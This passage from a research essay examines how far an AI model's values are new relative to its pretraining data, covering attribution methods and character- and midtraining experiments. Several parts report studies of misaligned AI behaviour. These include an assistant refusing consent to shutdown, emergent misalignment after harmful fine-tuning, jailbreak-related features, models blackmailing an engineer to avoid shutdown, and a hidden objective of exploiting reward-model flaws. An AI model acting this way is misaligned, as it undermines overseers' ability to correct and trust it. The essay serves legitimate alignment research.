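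The graded result is also fragile. On almost any moral question, at least 1% of writers disagree with the majority. If 1% of the texts at each level take the minority view, every one of the model's choices has some precedent in the corpus, and the divergence falls from 0.50 to 0.19.

It may be better to measure the rate directly. A researcher could have the base model continue stories about many characters, find the level at which each character gives up honesty for comfort, and check whether the trained model's level falls within their range. If 500 characters all switched between levels 2 and 6, a model that stayed honest until level 8 would have a trade-off that none of them showed. But the characters who switch at level 6 already care more about honesty than those who switch at level 2, so training might have moved the model further in a direction it had learned in pretraining, which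 Boden would probably call exploration.

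## New as not caused by pretraining documents

Under the last definition, which is causal, a value is new to the degree that removing the relevant pretraining documents and repeating the same post-training would leave the trained disposition unchanged. Measuring how far a trained value lies from the combinations in the corpus doesn't settle whether the corpus helped to produce it, because post-training alone might have been enough, or the model might have needed texts that look nothing like the value.

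Suppose an assistant tells users unwelcome truths in 90% of test dilemmas. If a model pretrained without documents about candour does so in 88% of them after the same post-training, the value is almost entirely new in this sense. If it does so in only 20%, the value depended heavily on those documents.

Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, define this effect for models that make predictions from tables of data, but the definition works for any model. The effect of removing a set of documents *S* from a corpus *D* is

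τ(*S*) = average of [*B*(model trained on *D*) − *B*(model trained on *D* without *S*)],

where *B* measures the behaviour and the average covers repeated training runs with different random seeds. They stress that τ describes a removal under one particular training procedure, so the same documents could matter more or less under another.

Someone still has to choose *S*, the set of documents to remove. Removing the whole corpus would eliminate every value, because the model could no longer read the dilemmas. Post-training can also reintroduce the removed material, as happened when feedback from Claude gave talkie modern habits.

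Retraining on a filtered corpus measures τ directly but requires a new pretraining run for each *S*. Training data attribution is an attempt to estimate, from an existing model, which documents caused a behaviour.

### Influence functions

The best-known method of attribution comes from statistics, where influence functions date from the 1970s. The idea is to give one training document slightly more weight and calculate how the trained model would shift. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the influence of a document *z* on a quantity *f* as

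influence = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and *f* could be the log-probability of a particular answer. The loss *L*(*z*, θ) is the model's prediction error on the document, and its gradient ∇*L* is the direction of parameter change that increases that error fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The Hessian matrix *H* describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the movement larger in directions that the other documents constrain less. The gradient ∇*f* converts this movement into a change in the answer's log-probability.

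With a single parameter, each term is a number. If ∇*L* is −2, *H* is 4 and ∇*f* is 3, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. Dividing by the number of training documents gives the estimated effect of adding one more copy of *z*, which is 0.0015 for a corpus of 1,000 documents. Removing *z* should have the opposite effect, −0.0015.

Influence functions work well for simple models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which brought the method to deep learning, compares its estimates with actual retraining for a basic classifier of handwritten digits, and the two match closely. The estimates often don't match retraining for neural networks, and Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain why in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* The formula assumes that training reached a unique lowest point of the loss, but a large network has many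 equally good settings, and its developers usually stop training before reaching any of them.

Bae and colleagues showed that the estimates instead approximate what they call the proximal Bregman response function. It describes how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit *z* a little better, with a penalty for changing its other predictions or moving its parameters far. This differs from retraining the model without *z*. Adjusting the finished model to fit a story better might hardly change it, even if that story was important early in pretraining because it gave the model its first rough concept of candour.

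Large models also need shortcuts. For a model with 52 billion parameters, *H* would have 52 billion rows and as many columns. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with an approximation that is always invertible. They treated each layer separately and built its part of the approximation from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, a technique called EK-FAC. They also left out the attention layers and searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, typically at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens. They checked the results against the proximal Bregman response function instead of retraining, which would have taken too much compute.

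### Tracing role-play to its sources

Grosse and colleagues applied this method to some alarming answers from an early AI assistant at Anthropic. When asked to consent to being shut down, the assistant refused and wrote that it enjoyed living and learning. The researchers looked for the pretraining passages that most increased the probability of this answer in four pretrained models, which ranged from 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

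For the largest model, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which the computer Hal wants its crew to stay. The next was about a man dying of thirst in a desert and facing a snake, and in another, the organs of a chronically ill person quarrelled with each other. For the smallest model, the top passages were about bishops in colonial America and coalition politics in Israel, and shared little with the answer except words such as "continue" and "existing". The contrast was similar for a plan to make paperclips at any cost. The largest model's top passages were nearly all articles about catastrophic risks from AI, while one of the smallest model's was the word "paper" repeated many times.

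They found no near-copies of the answers in the corpus and concluded that the models were imitating, at an abstract level, how certain characters behave. The passage about the man in the desert is especially relevant to the novelty of values, because a filter for text about AI, like the one Tice and colleagues used, would probably have left it in the corpus, and it may have contributed to the model's apparent wish to survive.

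No single passage contributed much. An influence of 1 means adding one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. None of the eight answers that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a passage with an influence above 1, and influences above 0.1 were rare. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer.

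These results give little evidence about what post-training added. Grosse and colleagues analysed only pretrained models, and they describe their findings as evidence about how an answer became available to fine-tuning, rather than why the finished assistant gave it. The assistant was also larger than any of the four models they analysed. So even if every estimate were accurate, the results would only help explain why the model was able to write the answer.

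### Villains on the web

The most thorough attempt to trace a trained disposition back to web text concerns emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 16.67% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and the subject. Copies trained on good answers about the same subjects did so at most 0.42% of the time.

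Vetter and colleagues compared the internal features of each pair and picked out 25 to 39 candidates per model whose descriptions suggested behavior such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. Increasing a single candidate made a well-behaved model misaligned in about a fifth of cases, while increasing a randomly chosen feature almost never did. The strongest candidate, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to talk a model into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode, and increasing it produced misaligned answers 62.08% of the time. Decreasing some of the candidates reduced misaligned answers from misaligned models to about 1%.

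Vetter and colleagues next looked for text that activates the features. They used a million web documents from Dolma 3, the corpus for Olmo 3, as a stand-in for the four models' pretraining data, which the developers haven't published. For each of 23 features, they ranked the documents by average activation. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking opinion pieces. Many were blog posts or fan pages about characters.

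They then tested whether such documents could themselves cause misalignment. For three of the features, they selected 1,000 retrieved documents, had a language model write a matching user prompt for each, and removed web formatting while keeping the human author's content and tone. Fine-tuning on these pairs did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.58%, for Gemma 3, and 32.08% of that model's answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote a new question and answer based on each document, fine-tuning Gemma 3 on the results gave 10.42% misaligned answers and 9.58% incoherent ones. Pairs generated this way for one Gemma model also caused misalignment in the other.

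The subject of the documents accounts for part of this. Synthetic pairs seeded with random web pages led to misaligned answers only 3.96% of the time in Gemma 3 at the same training settings. But the subject wasn't enough without either the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona formed in pretraining to the role of assistant. If so, the synthetic pairs would point to that persona efficiently and add little new content.

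This is decent evidence that the harmful features existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence that villains in web text created them. Vetter and colleagues say that their attribution is correlational, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the models trained on these documents. A feature may respond to villains because the model learned it from them, or because the model learned it elsewhere and villains also match it. All four models had already been post-trained, so the feature for jailbreak attempts may come partly from safety training, which often includes such attempts.

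The human-written documents' failure in fine-tuning doesn't rule them out as a cause either. Fine-tuning a finished model on a fan page about a villain is a different intervention from removing that page from pretraining. The page could have helped teach the model what villains are like and still be a poor way to turn an assistant into one. Vetter and colleagues say the direct test would be to filter out or add such documents during pretraining, which they couldn't afford. Tice and colleagues' filtered corpus doesn't provide that test because it still contained text about human villains.

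### When a thousand documents teach the same thing

Philosophers call an event overdetermined when it has several causes, each of which would have been enough on its own. If two people throw stones at a window at the same moment, the window would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. A model's learning about most values in a large corpus is probably overdetermined too. Thousands of documents praise candour, so the model would have learned about it even if any one of them had been missing.

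Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents about candour. Each independently has a 1% chance of giving the model a usable concept of it, and one success is enough. With *n* documents, the model learns the concept with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

With all 1,000 documents, the probability is 99.996%. Removing any one of them lowers it by 0.00004 percentage points. Removing all of them lowers it to zero, but the usual estimate of a group's influence, the sum of its members' individual influences, gives a drop of only 0.04 points.

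| Documents removed | Chance of learning the concept | Actual drop, in points | Drop predicted by adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.996% | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| 900 | 63.4% | 36.6 | 0.04 |
| 990 | 9.6% | 90.4 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 99.996 | 0.04 |

Someone who looked only at the influence of each individual document would wrongly conclude that the documents had no effect and that the trained value was new. Removing a random half of the documents would seem to confirm this.

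Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, show why adding up individual documents' effects underestimates the effect of removing similar documents together, and they add a correction for every pair in the group. With small networks and simpler classifiers, the corrected estimate tracked the results of actual retraining much better. In the example, a correction for pairs raises the predicted effect of removing all 1,000 documents from 0.04 to 0.26 points, still far from 100 because the effect depends on groups larger than pairs.

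Adding up the estimated influences of individual documents often ranks groups of documents correctly, even when it gets the sizes of their effects wrong. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that predicted and actual effects correlated well across many kinds of group despite large errors, but they also showed that this need not hold in general. A good ranking helps a developer who wants to delete the worst data, but it is less useful for judging novelty, which depends on whether the effect is close to zero.

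The experimenter therefore has to remove the whole group and retrain the model, which again requires finding every document. If the search had 81% recall, as in Ceron and colleagues' test on left-leaning text, it would miss 190 of the 1,000 documents, and the model would still learn the concept about 85% of the time. The experimenter would see a drop of 15 percentage points and underestimate how much the corpus contributed to the value.

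### Checking attributions by retraining

Researchers can test an attribution by removing the documents it ranks highest, retraining, and comparing the resulting model with one retrained after a random removal of the same size. Such tests give mixed results even where they are feasible. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods for language models on selecting training data, filtering out toxic text and tracing facts. No method was best at all three tasks, and simpler baselines were often competitive.

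Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative check in *MathaMAGICal*. They trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on web text and four kinds of arithmetic material. They then used MAGIC, which traces each document's effect through every training step instead of estimating it from the finished model alone. They scored the method by the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss after retraining without some of the data. Over windows of 100 steps, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99 for the 152-million-parameter model. Over the whole run of 30,518 steps, nearly half of the smaller model's influence scores grew too large for the computer to represent. Limiting their growth fixed that, but the correlation was only about 0.2, and pretraining runs for large models are much longer.

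Lee and colleagues also found that changing the random seed, batch size or optimiser produced almost unrelated rankings of the same blocks of text by score (a correlation of at most 0.09). Patterns for whole kinds of material, however, were consistent between runs. It may therefore make more sense to ask which kind of document made a model candid than which individual document did, since a rerun would give a different answer about individual documents.

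Average influence scores can be misleading. The scores of worked arithmetic examples averaged close to zero because strongly helpful and strongly harmful blocks nearly cancelled out. But when Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples from a later stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems. It solved 148 after a random deletion of the same size. The worked examples shared the format of the test, so the model may have lost the format as well as the skill.

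Knowing where data came from is no substitute for retraining without it, because an attribution method can find documents that look like the right source without finding the ones that most affected the behaviour. Bouadi and colleagues generated 5,000 artificial training tasks and recorded how they made each one, including whether it contained a misleading shortcut. Two attribution methods, used to explain a model's reliance on shortcuts, both ranked tasks with shortcuts highly. TracIn, which adds up similarities between gradients at several points in training, did so more strongly than influence functions (1.81 times the base rate, against 1.60). But removing the shortcut tasks that influence functions ranked highest changed the behaviour more than removing those that TracIn ranked highest.

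This kind of check is already practical for post-training data, because it doesn't require repeating pretraining. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, noticed that OLMo 2, an earlier Olmo model, sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. They ranked the 378,341 preference pairs by how closely each pair's effect on the model's internal activity matched this change in behaviour. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating the preference training reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced them by 78%. In many of the pairs, the compliant answer had been wrongly marked as the better one.

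That is strong evidence of a cause in post-training, but it doesn't show that pretraining contributed nothing. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that influence scores can also identify fine-tuning data that raises or lowers emergent misalignment. However, the most influential examples differed between models, and the experimenters found no convincing explanation of what made them influential. The models may have responded differently to the same examples because of their earlier training.

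### When the model writes its own training data

Attribution is harder for reinforcement learning because the model learns from answers it generates. A change in pretraining changes those answers, which changes what the model learns and how it answers later. Repeating "the same post-training" after removing documents from pretraining can therefore mean two things. An experimenter could use the same prompts and rewards and let the new model write its own answers, or could train it on the old model's answers. The first option measures the full effect of the removed documents, while the second leaves out their effect on the answers used for training.

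*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) proposes a method that avoids the circle by attributing one short stretch of training at a time. It concedes that the resulting scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning, so we can't use them to tell what would have happened without a given answer.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested several attribution methods on a behaviour with a known cause. Its test kit, BehaviorTrace, trains a small Qwen model to reply to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, some of the answers containing "QZXBT" received a bonus. In a closely related set-up, retraining without the rewarded answers reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while retraining without the same number of other answers made no difference.

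The methods found the steps in which the model learned something, but not the answers that taught it the habit. About 40% of the answers they ranked highest were among the rewarded ones, compared with 9% by chance, but ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients, with no reference to the habit, did about as well. In this form of reinforcement learning, a step changes the model only if the answers to a prompt receive different rewards, and the planted bonus created such differences. Among the early steps alone, the methods did no better than chance.

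Looking at individual answers didn't help much. An answer's fluency predicted whether it contained the planted word at least as well as any gradient method did. After Nautiyal corrected for fluency, the main method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three runs, where 0.5 is chance. When the model from the second run wrote a fresh set of answers, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The only signal that held up in every run was at the level of single tokens, where the gradient for the planted word pointed in the same direction as the habit. A value such as candour has no planted word, so it isn't obvious where to look for the equivalent signal.

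The experiment also used ten training examples that played a role like pretraining's on a small scale. Nautiyal trained the model on these examples of the habit first because reinforcement learning couldn't produce it alone. In one run of the related set-up, the model still showed the habit about 65% of the time after the rewarded answers had gone. By one measure, reinforcement learning contributed the other 35 percentage points in that run, but it couldn't have contributed anything without the earlier examples.

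### Why the shares need not add up

It is tempting to want a single split, such as 70% from pretraining and 30% from post-training. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, offer something like this for individual responses. Each layer of a language model adds something to a running total. For each layer of the fine-tuned model, they compute what the corresponding layer of the base model would have added given the same input, and count the difference as fine-tuning's part. If *P* is the sum of the base layers' contributions at the last token and *F* the sum of the differences, then

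TuCo = |*F*| / (|*P*| + |*F*|),

where |·| adds up the absolute values of the numbers in a list. If |*P*| is 8 and |*F*| is 2, fine-tuning's share is 20%.

TuCo measures a real effect. For eight of nine open models, a random chat prompt had a higher TuCo than a random piece of web text at least 89% of the time. Prompts designed to get past a model's safety training lowered TuCo, and successful ones lowered it more. Scaling *F* up by a quarter made Llama 2 13B 24% more likely to endorse Christian beliefs.

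But Nuti and colleagues define pretraining's share as 1 − TuCo, so the two shares sum to 1 by definition. The shares also measure the size of each contribution rather than its effect on the answer. Suppose fine-tuning makes one small change in the first layer and leaves the later layers unchanged, and those layers turn the small change into a frank answer instead of a flattering one. Nearly everything the later layers add counts as pretraining, so TuCo is tiny, even though the answer would have been flattering without fine-tuning. Post-training could therefore select a value through a small change and still appear to have been hardly involved.

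Causal shares, measured by removal, don't have to add up to 100%. Lee and colleagues provide a clear case. They pretrained small models on either code or web text, with no arithmetic in either, and then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. These are the numbers of test problems solved, out of 200:

| Pretraining | Without arithmetic training | With arithmetic training |
|---|---|---|
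| Web text | 0 | 26 |
| Code | 0 | 130 |

Removing the arithmetic training from the code model loses all 130 correct answers, so that training was responsible for 100% of them. Replacing the code with web text loses 104, so the code was responsible for 80%. The two shares add up to 180% because most of the correct answers needed both. With overdetermination, the shares add up to less than 100%. If either stage alone had been enough for the full score, removing just one would have lost no correct answers, and each share would be zero.

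One way to make the shares add up is the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages what each stage contributes over every order in which the stages could be added. Code contributes nothing when added first and 104 when added second, so it gets 52 of the 130 correct answers. Arithmetic training contributes 26 when added first and 130 when added second, so it gets 78. But neither share predicts the effect of removing a stage, which the causal definition of novelty depends on.

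By that definition, the code model's skill was about 20% new relative to the code it was pretrained on, since 26 of the 130 correct answers would have remained without that code. The figure also depends on how long the arithmetic training lasted. With more arithmetic training, the web model might well have caught up, and the same skill would then have counted as entirely new.

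## Where the definitions disagree and what would separate them

The five definitions often give different answers about the same value. The table applies them to four values: ordinary helpfulness, comfort with being switched off, a preference for owls and acacia trees over all other animals and trees, and a drive to keep users engaged for as long as possible. The table marks an answer as measured if an experiment tested that value or a group of choices that includes it. The other answers are inferred from argument or from evidence about other values.

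| Value | Absent from the text | Constructed | Costly in bits | Unfamiliar combination | Not caused by pretraining documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Old (inferred) | Old (measured) | Old (inferred) | Old (inferred) | Old (inferred) |
| Comfort with being switched off | Old but rare (inferred) | Unclear | Old (inferred) | Partly new (inferred) | Old (measured) |
| Liking owls and acacias best | New as a pair (inferred) | New as a pair (measured) | Old (inferred) | New as a pair (inferred) | New (inferred) |
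| Drive for engagement | Old (inferred) | Possibly new (inferred) | Old (inferred) | Old (inferred) | Unclear |

Only three of the 20 answers are measured. All five definitions call helpfulness old, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

A search of the corpus would probably find no page that ranks owls first among animals and acacias first among trees. The instruction "Prefer owls to all other animals and acacias to all other trees" has 63 characters and takes fewer than 100 bits to send to a model that has learned English. These results are compatible because the search checks which documents exist, while the bit count measures how much information a trainer has to add.

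The causal definition gives a misleading answer for comfort with being switched off. The model that Tice and colleagues trained without text about AI chose misaligned actions, such as avoiding shutdown, less often than the unfiltered model (31% versus 45% before post-training), and a difference remained after both received the same post-training. Pretraining documents affected this group of dispositions, so the value counts as old under the causal definition. But those documents made the aligned choice less likely, and someone told that a value is old would expect the corpus to have helped produce it.

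People have been writing about how to hold an audience at least since Scheherazade, who put off her execution by breaking off her stories at dawn. So the drive for engagement isn't new as text, and it is also short to describe. Training might still have constructed it as the persona-switching routine that Marks and colleagues describe. Searching the corpus can turn up the goal, but it can't show whether a model pursues it through a character who wants attention or through such a routine. The two should behave differently in new situations. The character would probably also write a cliffhanger into a newsletter, while a crude routine might work only in chat. There seems to be no published test of this.

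### Experiments that install unusual values

The measured answer about owls and acacias comes from *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which used invented characters. Hahm and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 documents, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and passages from novels, about Acaciawl, a character who likes owls and acacias best. They trained two open models on these documents, mixed with ordinary web text, and then on 1,000 questions and answers in which the model names the owl as its favourite animal. They did the same with an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity, and with Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships.

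Training on the documents alone never produced the second trait, such as liking acacias. After training on the answers alone, the model favoured owls but never chose acacias. After both kinds of training, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. So the documents created a link that the models had lacked, and the later training on the answers selected the character that the documents described.

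The effect was also selective. When Hahm and colleagues trained the model to show a different trait of the same kind, such as liking eagles, the second trait appeared in at most 10% of answers. This selectivity is less impressive for Acaciawl because the model could have learned it from the documents. The instructions for writing them stated that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree.

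Anthropic has tried to get a similar effect with the constitution for its Claude models, a long description of the character that its developers want. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) hoped that a model that had learned the whole description would need examples of only some of the traits. They cite as a precedent *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), which gave a model a secret aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. In that study, too, training on some of a character's traits brought out the rest.

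Kutasov and colleagues tested their models in scenarios where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

The amount of training data poorly predicts how far a value generalizes. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user about an ethical dilemma. It improved about as much as a model trained on 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. The advice data also gave better results on a broader set of alignment tests.

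*Story Imprinting* reports an effect from a still smaller amount. GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories, of which only 100 showed a helpful character giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The Assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. The test conversations covered situations that were not in the stories.

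Much of the data can also come from models themselves. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three open models to take on each of 11 characters, ranging from loving to malicious. They described each character in about ten first-person sentences. A larger model answered questions in character, and they trained the smaller model to favor those answers over its own. The smaller model then generated 12,000 transcripts in which it reflected on its character or talked to itself, and was trained on those too.

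To see how far the characters spread, Maiya and colleagues repeatedly told each model to adopt one of two traits from a list of about 150 without revealing its choice, and had another model judge which it had chosen. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after. Ten sentences, together with what the models had already learned, were enough to determine much of how they ranked 150 traits. Counting the 12,000 transcripts would therefore greatly overstate how much information the developers supplied.

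It is harder to say whether documents teach values better than example answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to show compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test when trained on about 3,000 documents and 40% when trained on example answers with similar content. The documents also led it to show more compassion towards people. But the documents contained 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the answers only 0.19 million, so the difference in scores may just reflect the amount of text.

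Values can spread without any such documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvements extended beyond the subjects covered in training and persisted under adversarial prompts meant to undo them.

### Whether knowing a description makes a value available

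Researchers disagree about whether later training can select a value when the model has learned what it requires from descriptions but has never seen an example of someone acting on it. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, though it had been shown no examples. Hahm and colleagues found something similar. After they trained a model on the documents about Acaciawl, a prompt telling it to favour owls was enough to make it choose acacias 56% of the time, compared with 0% without the documents.

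The strongest evidence on the other side comes from an invented world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading runs. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* describes a seven-clause charter for these dispatchers. The midtraining documents covered all seven clauses, but the later examples covered only five. Midtraining raised how often the models followed the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses but didn't show any dispatcher following them.

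A model's knowledge of the charter also predicted its conduct poorly. After midtraining and further training on 8,192 examples that fitted both the charter and the pursuit of profit, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time when the two conflicted. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, but the model still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew.

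OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar limit in a model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AI systems, and another on the same amount of text about badly behaved ones. After further training in reasoning, the copies differed on questions like those in the documents. On most tests with more realistic conversations, they scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a copy trained on neither set. Training on text about AI safety may have helped whether or not the AI systems in it behaved well.

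The dispute is partly about what "available" means. Descriptions clearly can make a value available to a model that is told to act on it, and they can make it easier for later examples to bring the value out. They are much less reliable at getting a model to follow a rule by default when no example shows the rule. The owl and charter experiments may also differ partly because the charter task is harder. Naming a favourite tree takes one word, while following the charter means comparing several crews on their skills, recent work and rank.

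### Whether the level of description is a convention

Whether a corpus contains a value depends on how closely a text has to match the value to count. One view is that this threshold is only a convention, like deciding how many trees make a forest. Another is that some thresholds are right because they mark how close a match must be for the text to affect what a model learns.

Hahm and colleagues found evidence for the second view. They added 1,000 documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, and used a language model to check that no document in the corpus paired whisky with the rubber-duck style. They then trained the model under study only to explain science like a rubber duck, and it recommended whisky in 64% of answers to questions that tested for this. Checking documents one at a time for both traits would have missed this connection, which the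 model had learned through the trait that both characters shared.

Small details can also matter more than a human reader would expect. Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* used stories in which helpful characters have one of two odd habits, such as comparing things to otters. Characters with one habit own mugs or diplomas from elite universities, while characters with the other own ones from less prestigious universities. The universities play no part in the plot, so someone summarising the stories would probably leave them out. After training, the Assistant showed the elite group's habit 49.6% of the time and the other group's habit 21.7% of the time.

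These results suggest that the level is not purely a convention, though the right one may differ between models. Grosse and colleagues found that the passages that most influenced their smallest model shared words with its answer, while those that most influenced the largest shared themes with it. So a paraphrase might count as a new text for a small model and an old one for a large model. The choice is still a matter of convention when two ways of classifying the texts predict the same behaviour. For example, if advice to parents and advice to assistants have the same effect on training, it doesn't matter whether we say they express one value or two.

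### Whether "new" predicts anything extra

Developers want to know how far a value will spread and how well it will survive further training. If the number of bits, the amount of data and the shape of the learning curve already predict both, then calling the value new does not improve the predictions.

Existing evidence shows no clear relationship between a value's novelty and its durability. Compassion for animals is old by almost any definition, but in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment the advantage of the documents had disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The effect of Claude's constitution, which prescribes several traits that are rare in fiction, survived reinforcement learning. The two cases are hard to compare, though, because that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour and so probably supported the constitution's effect.

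The dispatcher experiments allow a fairer comparison. Some models had learned from midtraining to pursue profit, and others to follow the charter. When 2% of the later examples favoured the opposite motive, profit-seeking choices fell from 92% to 46% in the first group, while charter-following choices fell from 90% to 13% in the second. Profit is an old motive and the charter is invented, so this could mean that new values are more fragile. But "choose the cheapest crew" is also a far shorter rule than the charter, and the same result might have been predicted just from the number of bits each rule takes.

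To find out whether novelty matters separately, researchers would need to measure the bits, data and learning curve for many values. They could fit a formula that predicts spread and durability from these measurements, add whether each value is new under each definition, and check whether the predictions improve for values they had not used to fit it.

### A graded-dose experiment

A single experiment could test all five definitions by varying how many documents describe a value. The target value could be the invented rule "When you help someone make something, leave the last step to them". The control could be a rule of almost the same length, such as "When you recommend something to someone, name its worst flaw first".

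The experimenter removes documents about both rules and their close analogues, such as advice to let a child place the last piece of a jigsaw, from a corpus. The experimenter then pretrains seven models. One trains on the filtered corpus alone. Three train on the filtered corpus with 10, 1,000 or 100,000 documents about the target rule added back, and the other three train on it with the same numbers of documents about the control rule added back.

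All seven models then go through the same general post-training. Finally, the experimenter trains one copy of each model on the target rule and another on the control rule, using the same dilemmas in the same order. At every dose, one twin has already been trained on documents about the target and the other on documents about the control, so the experimenter can compare how each rule is learned with and without documents about it. Averaging over the two rules cancels out any difference in how hard they are to learn.

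If each document has about 600 words, or 800 tokens, the largest dose is 80 million tokens, which is 0.015% of a 550-billion-token corpus like the one Tice and colleagues used. The documents should replace ordinary text and appear evenly throughout pretraining, because adding them back later could fail. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) reports that a model lost a rule when its supporting text was removed from pretraining, and that restoring the same amount of text did not reliably bring the rule back, whether the text came evenly, early or late.

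The characters in the target documents should also share an irrelevant trait, such as liking acacias best, while those in the control documents prefer larches. The dilemmas never mention trees, so if a model starts to favour acacias after learning to leave the last step to the user, training has probably selected both the rule and the character from the documents.

For each model, the experimenter looks for the shortest program that installs the rule and measures excess description length after, say, 10, 40, 160 and 640 dilemmas. Comparing the models with and without documents measures causation directly and shows whether attribution methods can find documents known to matter. To test spread, the experimenter gives the models dilemmas in areas the training did not cover, and tasks they have to start and then stop at the right point, before finishing. Repeating these tests after 5,000 unrelated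 examples measures durability.

People who use a definition usually assume that it identifies something important about training. The table gives the predictions that follow from that assumption, because a definition itself can't be false.

| What makes a value new | Bits and curve shape | Attribution | Spread to new situations | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence from the text | Both change between 0 and 10 documents, then stay the same | The first few documents do all the work | Wider with 10 documents than with none, then constant | 10 documents have no effect, but 100,000 do |
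| Construction | Above some dose, bits drop and a rising curve becomes a falling one | Documents matter as a group that describes a character | Wide above that dose, and the liking for acacias appears too | Bits drop and the curve falls, but the liking for acacias never appears |
| Cost in bits | Bits fall as documents supply more of the rule; the shape doesn't matter | Documents matter to the extent that they save bits | Equal for models that need equally many bits | Models need equally many bits, but the rule spreads much further in one |
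| Compositional distance | The largest change is between 0 and 10 documents, with slow gains after that | Documents with the closest combinations matter most | Wider as distance falls | Varied documents increase the distance but also widen the spread |
| Independence from pretraining documents | No definite prediction | Removing all the documents matters; removing a few from 100,000 doesn't | Unchanged by the documents if the value is new | The answer reverses when post-training lasts a little longer |

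The absence and distance definitions make similar predictions except at higher doses. With the usual exponent of 0.1, going from 10 documents to 1,000 increases the documents' contribution to the overlap by 58%, and going from 1,000 to 100,000 increases it by another 58%. If a model kept improving at this rate, that would support the distance definition over simple absence.

Stating the whole rule takes fewer than 100 bits, so the documents can't save many bits just by stating it. If the shortest program became several thousand bits shorter at the highest dose, the documents must have supplied something else, such as how to handle hard cases. If the experimenter had searched equally hard for every program, this would be good evidence that knowing a value involves more than understanding the sentence that describes it.

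To separate the selection definition from the definition that counts bits, an experimenter could take the model that received no documents and train it on answers it wrote when shown the rule. Training would continue until it followed the rule in familiar situations as often as the model that had read 100,000 documents. If both models then followed the rule equally often in new situations, the documents would have contributed nothing that a short statement of the rule could not. If the model trained on documents followed it much more often, the number of bits in the statement would be a poor measure of what pretraining supplies.

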